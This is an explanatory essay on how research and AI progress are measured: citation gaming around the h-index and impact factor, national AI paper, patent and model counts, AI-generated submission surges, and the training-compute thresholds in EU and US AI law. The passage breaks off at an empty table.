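In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, which describes individual researchers, whereas the impact factor describes journals. *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* defines a researcher's h-index as the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. A chemist whose six papers have 25, 12, 8, 5, 5 and 1 citations has an h-index of 5, because five of them have at least 5 citations but not all six have at least 6. Hirsch preferred this to total citations because a few big hits, perhaps with many co-authors, can inflate a total. If the chemist's most-cited paper went from 25 citations to 2,500, her h-index would still be 5.

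The h-index is easier to raise in other ways. The chemist could lift hers to 6 with seven more citations, one each to her fourth and fifth papers and five to her sixth, and she could supply all seven by citing herself in her next five papers. Typical values also differ between disciplines, and *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research valid across disciplines* reports that even the ten highest scorers in physics have very different values from the ten highest in biology. Hirsch wrote in 2020 that the index could have severe unintended consequences.

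Under a 2010 Italian law, anyone who wants a post as an associate or full professor first needs a national qualification. For candidates in the sciences and engineering, a government agency sets thresholds for the number of articles, the number of citations and the h-index, and a candidate must pass at least two of the three before a committee considers the case. At first the thresholds were the median scores of professors already at that rank, so a candidate for full professor had to outperform half of current full professors on at least two of the measures. Self-citations count towards the thresholds.

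Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked in national data for a response to such evaluation. For each of eleven rich countries, they calculated the percentage of citations to its papers that came from papers with an author in the same country. This measure captures both self-citation and citation clubs, whose members cite one another without writing papers together. Italy's figure rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, close to the eleven-country average of 1.2. From 2008 to 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, compared with an average of 4.0, and reached 30.7%, the highest in Europe.

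The rise started around 2010, slightly before the rules took effect, but this fits their explanation because the figures are arranged by publication year, and a paper from 2010 receives most of its citations later. International collaboration can also raise the percentage, because a paper by Italian and French authors counts as domestic for both countries. Baccini and colleagues considered other explanations and judged the pattern strongly suggestive of gaming. They also cite a study by Seeber and colleagues of individual scientists in four Italian fields, which found that those who needed to meet the thresholds cited themselves significantly more after 2010. Both the national and the individual data are consistent with gaming, although neither can separate strategic citations from deserved ones.

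### Citation rings and second affiliations

Journals can trade citations too. In 2012 the publishing researcher Phil Davis described on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen a review article in Medical Science Monitor with 490 references. Of these, 445 were to papers that another journal, Cell Transplantation, had published in 2008 and 2009, the two years that counted towards its next impact factor. Most of the review's authors sat on Cell Transplantation's editorial board. In Brazil, the government graded graduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals in which their staff and students published. This led editors of several Brazilian medical journals to arrange to publish articles that cited one another's recent papers. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then owned the citation index, withheld the impact factors of four of these journals for a year. It excluded 66 of more than 10,000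 journals that year, most of them for citing themselves too much. Such checks catch extreme patterns, but a group of journals that spreads its citations more thinly may escape them.

University rankings led some universities to pay researchers to list them as an affiliation. The Shanghai ranking, first published in 2003, bases 20% of a university's score on how many of its staff are on a list of highly cited researchers. In 2011 the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee reported in Science that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia had offered more than 60 scientists on that list about $72,000 a year each. In return they would spend a few weeks there each year and name it as a second affiliation, while their research went on in the same laboratories as before.

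The Shanghai ranking later counted only researchers' main affiliations, and some Saudi universities began to pay researchers to change theirs. In 2023 the University of Córdoba in Spain suspended the chemist Rafael Luque without pay for 13 years because he had named King Saud University on his papers while holding a full-time post in Córdoba. Clarivate, which now produces the list of highly cited researchers that the ranking uses, removed more than 1,000 candidates in 2023 over suspected manipulation. It also left out mathematics, because in a field with few citations a small group can push its members onto the list.

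### Why administrators keep using them

Counts are much cheaper than expert panels, as the consultancy Technopolis Group (2015) noted in a policy brief. In a separate review, it estimated that the British assessment of 2014 cost £246 million, mostly in staff time. Panels also take time from senior scientists, who already review articles and grant applications.

Expert reviewers can also be biased. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold reported in Nature that women applying for postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council needed about two and a half times the publication score of the average man to receive the same competence rating. Applicants with ties to a committee member also did better, even though that member did not rate them. Wennerås and Wold could show this only because they had publication and citation counts to compare with the ratings. In a university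 system where professors appoint their former students, a rule that outsiders can check may be fairer than a committee, even if some candidates inflate their scores.

A count that works for large groups can fail badly for individual papers. Several studies found that citation measures agreed fairly well with the results of British panels, and some researchers proposed replacing the panels with them. But *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review for the British government, compared scores for individual papers and found that the metrics gave significantly different results from the experts. The agreement for whole departments also comes from years when the panels decided funding and inflating citations brought no extra money. By Goodhart's law, it might not last once citations decided funding.

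*The dangers of performance-based research funding in non-competitive higher education systems* (2018) argues that funding universities by their rankings on such scores will often miss the best researchers in systems like Italy's, where research performance varies more within universities than between them.

Spain's bonuses make the best case for rewarding a simple count of papers, because the government wanted more papers in international journals and got them. The count suited Australia less well because its government wanted better research but paid for more papers. A government can usually tell how closely an indicator matches its goal before attaching money to it.

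### DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and what changed

Journal editors and publishers who met at a cell biology conference in December 2012 drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). They called mainly for funders and universities to stop using journal-based numbers such as the impact factor to judge individual papers or scientists, including in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding. They wanted institutions to state their criteria openly and give a paper's content more weight than the journal that published it. They also wanted the companies that supply the numbers to publish their data and methods. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed the declaration.

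The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and three colleagues published in Nature in 2015, sets ten principles for using indicators to evaluate research. Under these principles, evaluators should use indicators to support expert judgement, measure performance against an institution's own mission, allow for differences between fields, and avoid false precision, such as reporting an impact factor to three decimal places. They should also let researchers check the data about themselves, expect indicators to change behaviour, and review and update the indicators regularly. In 2022 a European agreement went further and committed its signatories to base assessment mainly on peer review, abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index, and avoid using university rankings to assess researchers. Hundreds of universities and funders have since joined the coalition that promotes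 it.

It is easier to document who signed DORA than whether their practices changed. In a 2019 eLife paper, Erin McKiernan and colleagues studied the promotion and tenure rules of 129 American and Canadian universities. Among research-intensive universities, 40% mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, 13% urged caution and none prohibited it. The team collected the rules only a few years after DORA, and written rules do not show what committees say in private, but the declaration had clearly not displaced the impact factor.

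Some institutions have made firmer changes. British assessment panels may not use impact factors. Utrecht University in the Netherlands announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion. More than 150 Dutch academics signed a letter of protest because they feared that decisions would become more arbitrary and that Dutch scientists would lose ground abroad, where employers still used such metrics. In 2023 Utrecht also stopped supplying data for the Times Higher Education world ranking, to which most large universities still contribute.

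## Counts of AI papers, patents and models in national policy

Governments once compared their scientists by counting publications. They now compare their AI sectors in much the same way, but also count patents and models. Many of the figures they quote come from the AI Index, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) has produced since 2017. Media outlets and think tanks in the United States and elsewhere have cited the Index for years, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). One of the Index's main figures is each country's share of the world's AI papers, which depends on several choices by the compilers.

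### How compilers count AI papers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. It includes only papers in English, so research that appears only in Chinese is missing. The AI Index has used OpenAlex since 2025, so differences between the new figures and those in older editions are partly due to the change of database.

A program called the CSO Classifier identifies AI papers by comparing each title and abstract with a map of about 15,000 computer science topics. It looks for exact topic names and words with related meanings, then drops topics that do not fit the rest and adds the broader fields that the remaining ones belong to. By this method, researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, and AI made up 40.9% of all computer science papers. Because the program uses only titles and abstracts,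 authors could get a paper counted as AI by adding a fashionable term to the abstract.

Many papers have authors in several countries. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, which gives one full credit to every country where any author has an affiliation. Under fractional counting, each paper is worth one credit in total, and the authors' countries divide it. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that researchers in countries A, B and C write five papers together, each with five authors:

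| Paper | Authors in A | Authors in B | Authors in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Whole count** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Fractional count** | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Country A leads country B by four papers to three under whole counting, although B supplied three times as many authors. Fractional counting puts B far ahead. Whole counting measures reasonably well how many projects a country takes part in, but it overstates the contribution of countries whose researchers often join teams based elsewhere. It also credits each of an author's affiliations, so the second affiliations that some Saudi universities paid for would raise a country's total as well as a university's rank.

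Whole counting affects the published figures too. In Stanford HAI's counts of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the ten countries and territories shown received a total of 119 credits for 2023 and 155 for 2024. Australia's count rose from 2 to 14 and China's from 34 to 41, while the American count fell only from 50 to 46. Most of the gains therefore came from papers shared by several countries, and fractional counting would probably show smaller gains.

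Missing data is a bigger problem. OpenAlex had no country for 39.3% of the AI papers of 2024, more than it assigned to China (17.8%) and the United States (7.3%) combined. The American share fell by three percentage points that year while the unknown share jumped. Stanford HAI attributes the jump to changes in the database's coverage, so some of the American decline may be due to missing country data. Nobody knows how the papers without a country are distributed, but if they were spread like the rest, China's share would be about 29% and the American share about 12%.

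Compilers can also choose which papers to count. A raw total gives a landmark paper the same weight as one that nobody reads. Counting only the most-cited papers takes influence into account, but recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and the list keeps changing. Many AI researchers send their best work to a few selective conferences, so some analysts count the papers accepted there, and the result depends on which conferences they choose. Publication types can also be hard to separate. The text of the AI Index gives journals' share of AI papers in 2024 as 62.8%, but its chart shows 124,000 journal papers out of 258,000, or 48%.

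### Who leads depends on the count

Patents and models each have their own counting rules. Stanford HAI takes patents from a database run by the European Patent Office and counts those that patent offices have granted. For models it uses a list of "notable" ones that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works there. The two largest AI powers compare as follows:

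| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

Americans can quote the first two rows to argue for more research money, or the last two to reassure investors. Even the row on the most-cited papers is uncertain, because Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong's 15 papers separately. Adding Hong Kong to China would put China ahead if six or more of those papers had no co-author in mainland China.

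Patent counts are hard to compare because each country has its own rules on what can be patented. Chinese local governments also subsidized patents for many years, until the national patent office ordered them in 2021 to phase out the payments. After ten years, about 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citation from a later patent, against 19% of American ones, which suggests a difference in quality. But inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. Age also raises the American share of citations, since the United States received 42.8% of new AI patents in 2015 and those patents have had a decade to collect citations.

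The model count for the latest year is also usually too low, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. This probably explains two contradictory reports in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in the previous year and that the American count had also grown, while Stanford HAI wrote that releases had fallen in every major region. The Next Web probably compared the new figures with those in the previous edition, which had since gone out of date. Its figures for China's share of papers (23.2%) and patents (69.7%) also appear to come from the previous edition.

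### Rankings as goals and achievements

Governments cite these numbers publicly. Two days after the 2026 AI Index came out, a Chinese government website republished *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), a story by the state news agency Xinhua that opened with China's lead in papers, citations, patents and industrial robots. Because the story cited an American university, the achievement was harder for foreign readers to dismiss as propaganda.

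Other governments have set rankings as goals. Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI, launched in 2020, aimed to place the country among the top 15 in AI by 2030 and among the top 20 for peer-reviewed papers on data and AI. South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. By the count of notable models, it already is one, since it ranked third in 2025 with five models, four of them made by LG's research arm. China, in second place, had 30, a gap that a ranking does not show.

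Many governments also follow composite rankings, which combine dozens of indicators into one score. Since 2017, the British consultancy Oxford Insights has ranked governments by their readiness to use AI, and Stanford HAI offers an online tool that compares countries across many indicators. Errors in one indicator might cancel out errors in another, making a composite safer than any single number, but only if the indicators measure different things.

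### The 18-indicator study

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) offers some evidence on this, though its purpose was to test whether language models know basic facts about AI in different countries. Hung chose 18 indicators from a database of more than 24,000 and, to avoid asking about the same thing twice, measured how closely candidate indicators agreed. Hung used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of countries on two lists. It equals 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated.

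The numbers of AI papers and AI patents correlated at 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the year. The number of AI papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, correlated at 0.90 with the number of all AI papers. Countries ranked in exactly the same order by the power capacity of their AI computing clusters as by the total compute of the models they had trained. Hung dropped the most redundant indicators but kept both papers and patents, reasoning that academic research and industrial invention are different. That is a fair reason to keep both in a quiz, but in a composite ranking the two together carry more weight than is apparent from the formula.

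For example, suppose a ranking averages papers, patents and the quality of AI regulation, each with the same spread and a weight of one third. If papers and patents have a correlation of 0.75 and regulation is unrelated to both, the correlation of the final score with papers is

(1 + 0.75) / √(3 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.82,

while its correlation with regulation is only 1 / √4.5 = 0.47. A country could improve its regulation considerably and barely move. Part of the overlap is probably just size, since large countries have more of everything, and dividing by population would remove some of it. Hung did not analyse any published ranking, so the correlations show that common ingredients overlap, but not how far a particular league table would change without the overlap.

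The choice of indicators also depends on which data already exist. Hung's data cover 171 countries for papers and 115 for patents, but only 16 for the share of women among new computer science PhDs. The study sorts its indicators under eight themes of responsible AI, and the two under "Safety" are the total training compute and the total size of the models a country has released. Neither measures whether those models are safe, so a ranking built from these indicators would give a country a higher safety score for training larger models. The only indicator under "Accountability" is how often national legislators mentioned AI.

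Officials who ask a chatbot for such figures may get wrong ones. The four language models in Hung's test came within 10% of the correct value in only 27.4% of their answers, and in only 1.8% of their answers about training compute and model size. They almost never answered "I don't know."

### What the counts leave out

Paper counts are a poor indicator of who builds the most capable AI. Companies produced 91.6% of notable models in 2025 but only 11.5% of AI papers with a known author affiliation in 2024. They produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 for 2024, even as their share of notable models grew. A developer that stops publishing its methods lowers its country's share of papers without losing any capability.

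Model counts also omit models that companies keep secret for internal use, though Epoch AI can list an unreleased model if its developer has described it. Epoch AI's list gives every model equal weight, so OpenAI, with 19 models in 2025, contributed more to the American total than Anthropic, with seven, regardless of what the models could do. Companies now disclose less about the models they release, which makes it harder for outsiders to check which models belong on the list. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report the size of several of their largest models.

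A total count of AI papers also does not show what they are about. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with AI safety. This is still the most useful estimate, although it is old and depends heavily on what counts as safety. At the same rate, about 5,000 of the 258,000 AI papers from 2024 would be about safety.

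More recent figures cover responsible AI, a wider category that includes work on bias and governance. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, the AI Index counted 788 American and 322 Chinese papers on responsible AI at selected conferences in 2024, and 394 American and 812 Chinese papers in 2025. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's wider lead in publications. That lead could help explain the rise in Chinese papers, but it does not explain why the American number halved in a year. A change in the counting method seems at least as likely as a sudden drop in American interest.

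### Papers that cost almost nothing to write

Paper counts once indicated skill because a paper took skilled people months of work. AI has broken that link, most clearly in theoretical computer science, where researchers publish mathematical proofs. The programme committee of STOC, one of the field's two leading conferences, wrote in 2026 that authors can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. These papers may well be correct and valuable, but the committee worried that it would receive more submissions than it could handle and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

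Submissions had already surged at other conferences. They rose by 50% in a year at SODA, a conference on algorithms, and by 66% at ITCS, another theory conference. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

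The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions. It also made the papers public under their authors' names, so that people would have to take responsibility for their work. Under the STOC call for papers, authors must also disclose any substantial use of AI and submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the paper. Authors may use AI as much as they like, and reviewers may use it too.

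Even so, STOC's public list of submissions contains 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number and more than the committee's estimate. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read instead of 24. The limit restrains only the most prolific authors, not a larger number of people who each submit one or two papers. Nobody can tell how many papers would have arrived without the rules. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that the video would discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worried that the limit could hurt students whose advisers write many papers, and that the video could count against non-native English speakers.

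Hiring committees have the same problem, and a group of theory faculty has proposed a stricter limit. In a statement quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), the group asks departments to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones. It also asks them to test how well candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. The cut-off date treats older papers as better evidence of ability, because candidates mostly had to find those proofs themselves. Fortnow approves but asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first. He repeats an old joke that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well.

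Limits on how many papers an assessment considers are older than the AI boom. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts notes that Britain's national research assessment and the main German and Dutch funding agencies already consider only a few works per person, and recommends that hiring committees ask for three papers. Under such a rule, only an applicant's best three papers matter, so there is no reward for a fourth. Huiberts says the practice is far from universal, having applied for many jobs and found only one or two that used it.

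Even with a limit, a committee may not know who did the work. Kretschmer argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Fortnow expects authors to word these statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees start judging people by them. Goodhart's law would then apply to the disclosure as it did to the paper count. An interview or a blackboard talk is harder to fake but takes far more of the committee's time.

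The 2026 AI Index counts papers only up to 2024, when the total grew by 6.3%. If the delay stays the same, the surge of 2026 will first appear in the 2028 edition. By then a country could rise in the rankings just because its researchers adopted AI writing tools sooner or because its universities still paid researchers for publishing more papers, and officials could not tell from the total whether its science had become stronger.

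## How training compute is counted and written into law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which AI models need a closer look. Several laws now place duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of operations, usually 10^25 or 10^26. No instrument records this total during training, so developers have to estimate it. The European Commission (2025), which enforces the EU's AI Act, described two ways to do so in its guidelines for companies.

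### Estimating from the chips or from the model

One way is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training.

The peak is the speed that the manufacturer states for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is often less than half because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose that a developer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

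20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, but utilisation is harder to determine. The Commission assumed 50% in its own examples. If the chips in such a case reached only 35%, the true total would be 30% below the estimate. Peak speed is another possible source of error, because recent chips work about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that enters the peak speed for the wrong precision can be off by a factor of two.

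The other way is to start from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer uses nearly every parameter in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, almost the same as the example above.

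This method requires no information about chips. A developer knows both numbers exactly, but outsiders often know neither. The formula also fits only some designs. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so entering the full parameter count can overstate the compute several times over.

For long texts, the formula instead gives too low a total, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper the Commission cites for the formula, ignored this work because the width of their models (how many values represent each token) was much larger than a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. With a width of 10,000 and texts of 8,000 tokens, the missing work adds about 7%. With texts of 120,000 tokens, it could double the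 total. The Commission's guidelines compare the text's length with the number of parameters instead of the width, a test that practically every language model passes.

Developers may use any method as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure. For the example model, this gives a range of about 4.4 to 8.1 × 10^25. The whole range lies between the two common thresholds, so the error makes no legal difference. The error matters more for a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith, since the true figure could be just over 10^25. The Commission also asks for two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10^25, which is more precision than a 30% margin can support.

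### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute, arguing that it was the most suitable measure then available for finding general-purpose models that regulators should examine. One reason is that a developer must reserve chips well before a large training run, so it can estimate the total compute before the model exists. Benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user counts only after its release. In the example, the chips would pass 10^25 operations on the 15th of the 90 days, but the developer would know this beforehand from its plans.

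Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company renting out chips can report how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because no independent supplier has the records. Even a cloud company may not know how much of the computing was for training rather than answering users' questions.

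Above all, compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's average error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly as training compute grows, in patterns known as scaling laws. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which got almost no arithmetic problems right until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a regulator can expect a model trained with ten times the compute to be generally more capable, but cannot infer from compute which dangerous tasks it has learned.

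Heim and Koessler also considered compute hard to game. A developer that cuts training compute to stay under a threshold normally ends up with a weaker model, which is partly what the regulator wanted. This holds only for a given design and training method, and as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms from regulation, since they could never afford training runs that large.

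Even so, they want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They would let a regulator require some precautions from the start, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They accept that risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger, but consider them too difficult to obtain early on.

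The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly go out of date. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of the thresholds, which is to pick out models for further testing. Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since later tests can clear them at moderate cost. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which are not picked out for testing. A law that relies on compute therefore needs some other way to reach those models.

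### The EU's two thresholds

The Commission set the lower of the EU's two thresholds, 10^23 operations, in its guidelines. A model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Its developer must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

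The AI Act gives no compute figure for this category and mentions only models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size, and the results ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The model with the most compute had only about a quarter as many parameters as the model with the least. The Commission raised the threshold from an earlier draft after dropping several models that universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, so the threshold depends partly on which models officials considered typical.

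The act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then test the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer also loses the open-source exemptions. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice.

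The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before pretraining starts. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, since later training can still push the total above it.

Developers can contest the presumption when they notify the Commission. They have to show that their model is less capable than the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe, and the duties apply while it considers the case. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so a model that could not have been exempted in 2024 might qualify once newer models have overtaken it.

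The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider. *Article 52*, which contains these rules, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. These rules can catch dangerous small models that a compute threshold misses, but only if officials learn about them some other way.

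The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the guidelines, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

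In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. It postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, partly because technical standards were late, and banned tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the compute threshold, although the value was in dispute that year. The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text with the amendments included. The same article requires the Commission to change the number when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, but Parliament and the member states can still block it.

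### Which operations count in the EU

The total depends on what a developer includes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists and that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The AI Act covers more, since it includes all activities meant to improve the model before release. The Commission's guidelines settle individual cases much as the Frascati Manual does for research spending:

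| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a model that then teaches the new one (distillation) |
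| | Training an automatic grader for reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments and research from which only the staff learned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. Suppose the developer in the example has its 500-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion for further training. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so it uses 10^25 operations, which equals the EU threshold. Training on the selected tokens takes only 3 × 10^24. If the developer published the data, it could leave the operations used to write it out of its total.

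Companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The limit for the same model would then be about six times lower because the original developer kept its total secret.

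### American laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first government rule to use a training compute threshold. Companies that trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government, explain how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 at the time. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning or generating synthetic data counted toward the threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

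In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold. The bill would also have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, which he had vetoed. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes. The definition does not mention synthetic data. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model comes under the law only if it has used, or plans to use, that much compute itself.

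Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a model before release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. From 2027, a state agency will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

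New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to be close to California's law. Both laws use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), the state began registering developers in November 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

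The revenue test keeps the heaviest duties away from small companies even if large training runs become cheap, which is part of what Heim and Koessler wanted compute to achieve. Revenue is also easy to check from a company's accounts. But it measures commercial success, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a very large model without meeting the test.

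The example model, with 6.2 × 10^25 operations from pretraining, is above both European thresholds and below all the American ones:

| Rule | Threshold | Which compute counts | Duties above the threshold | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Training that directly changes the parameters | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Above |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | All training, plus generating private synthetic data | Notification, tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Above |
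| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Not specified | Reports to the federal government | Below |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Public information, incident reports; safety plan if revenue exceeds $500 million | Below |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 and revenue over $500 million | Much as in California | Registration, safety plan, incident reports | Below |

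Heim and Koessler favored counting only pretraining. They noted that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, with 14% the highest share they knew of for a large model. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. If so, the total would reflect little of the gain in capability even if it included the operations used after pretraining.

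The argument from small numbers is weaker now, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning. When Elon Musk's company xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. If the example developer used another 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.02 × 10^26, just over California's threshold. If it estimated utilisation during pretraining at 38% instead of 40%, the total for the same model would be 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

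## What compute thresholds miss and how they can be avoided

Lawmakers seldom revise compute thresholds, while developers change how they train models every few months. Better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute than the threshold. Developers also use more compute each year, so more models exceed it.

### How fast a threshold drifts

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues placed many benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and used it to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency. By their estimate, the compute that a given level of capability requires falls about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

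C / g^t operations,

and it falls to a lower threshold L after ln(C / L) / ln(g) years. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today and a threshold of 10^25, this gives 2.30 / 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. Earlier estimates of efficiency gains were lower, so the table also shows a threefold rate.

| Years from now | Compute needed, sixfold gains | Compute needed, threefold gains |
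|---|---|---|
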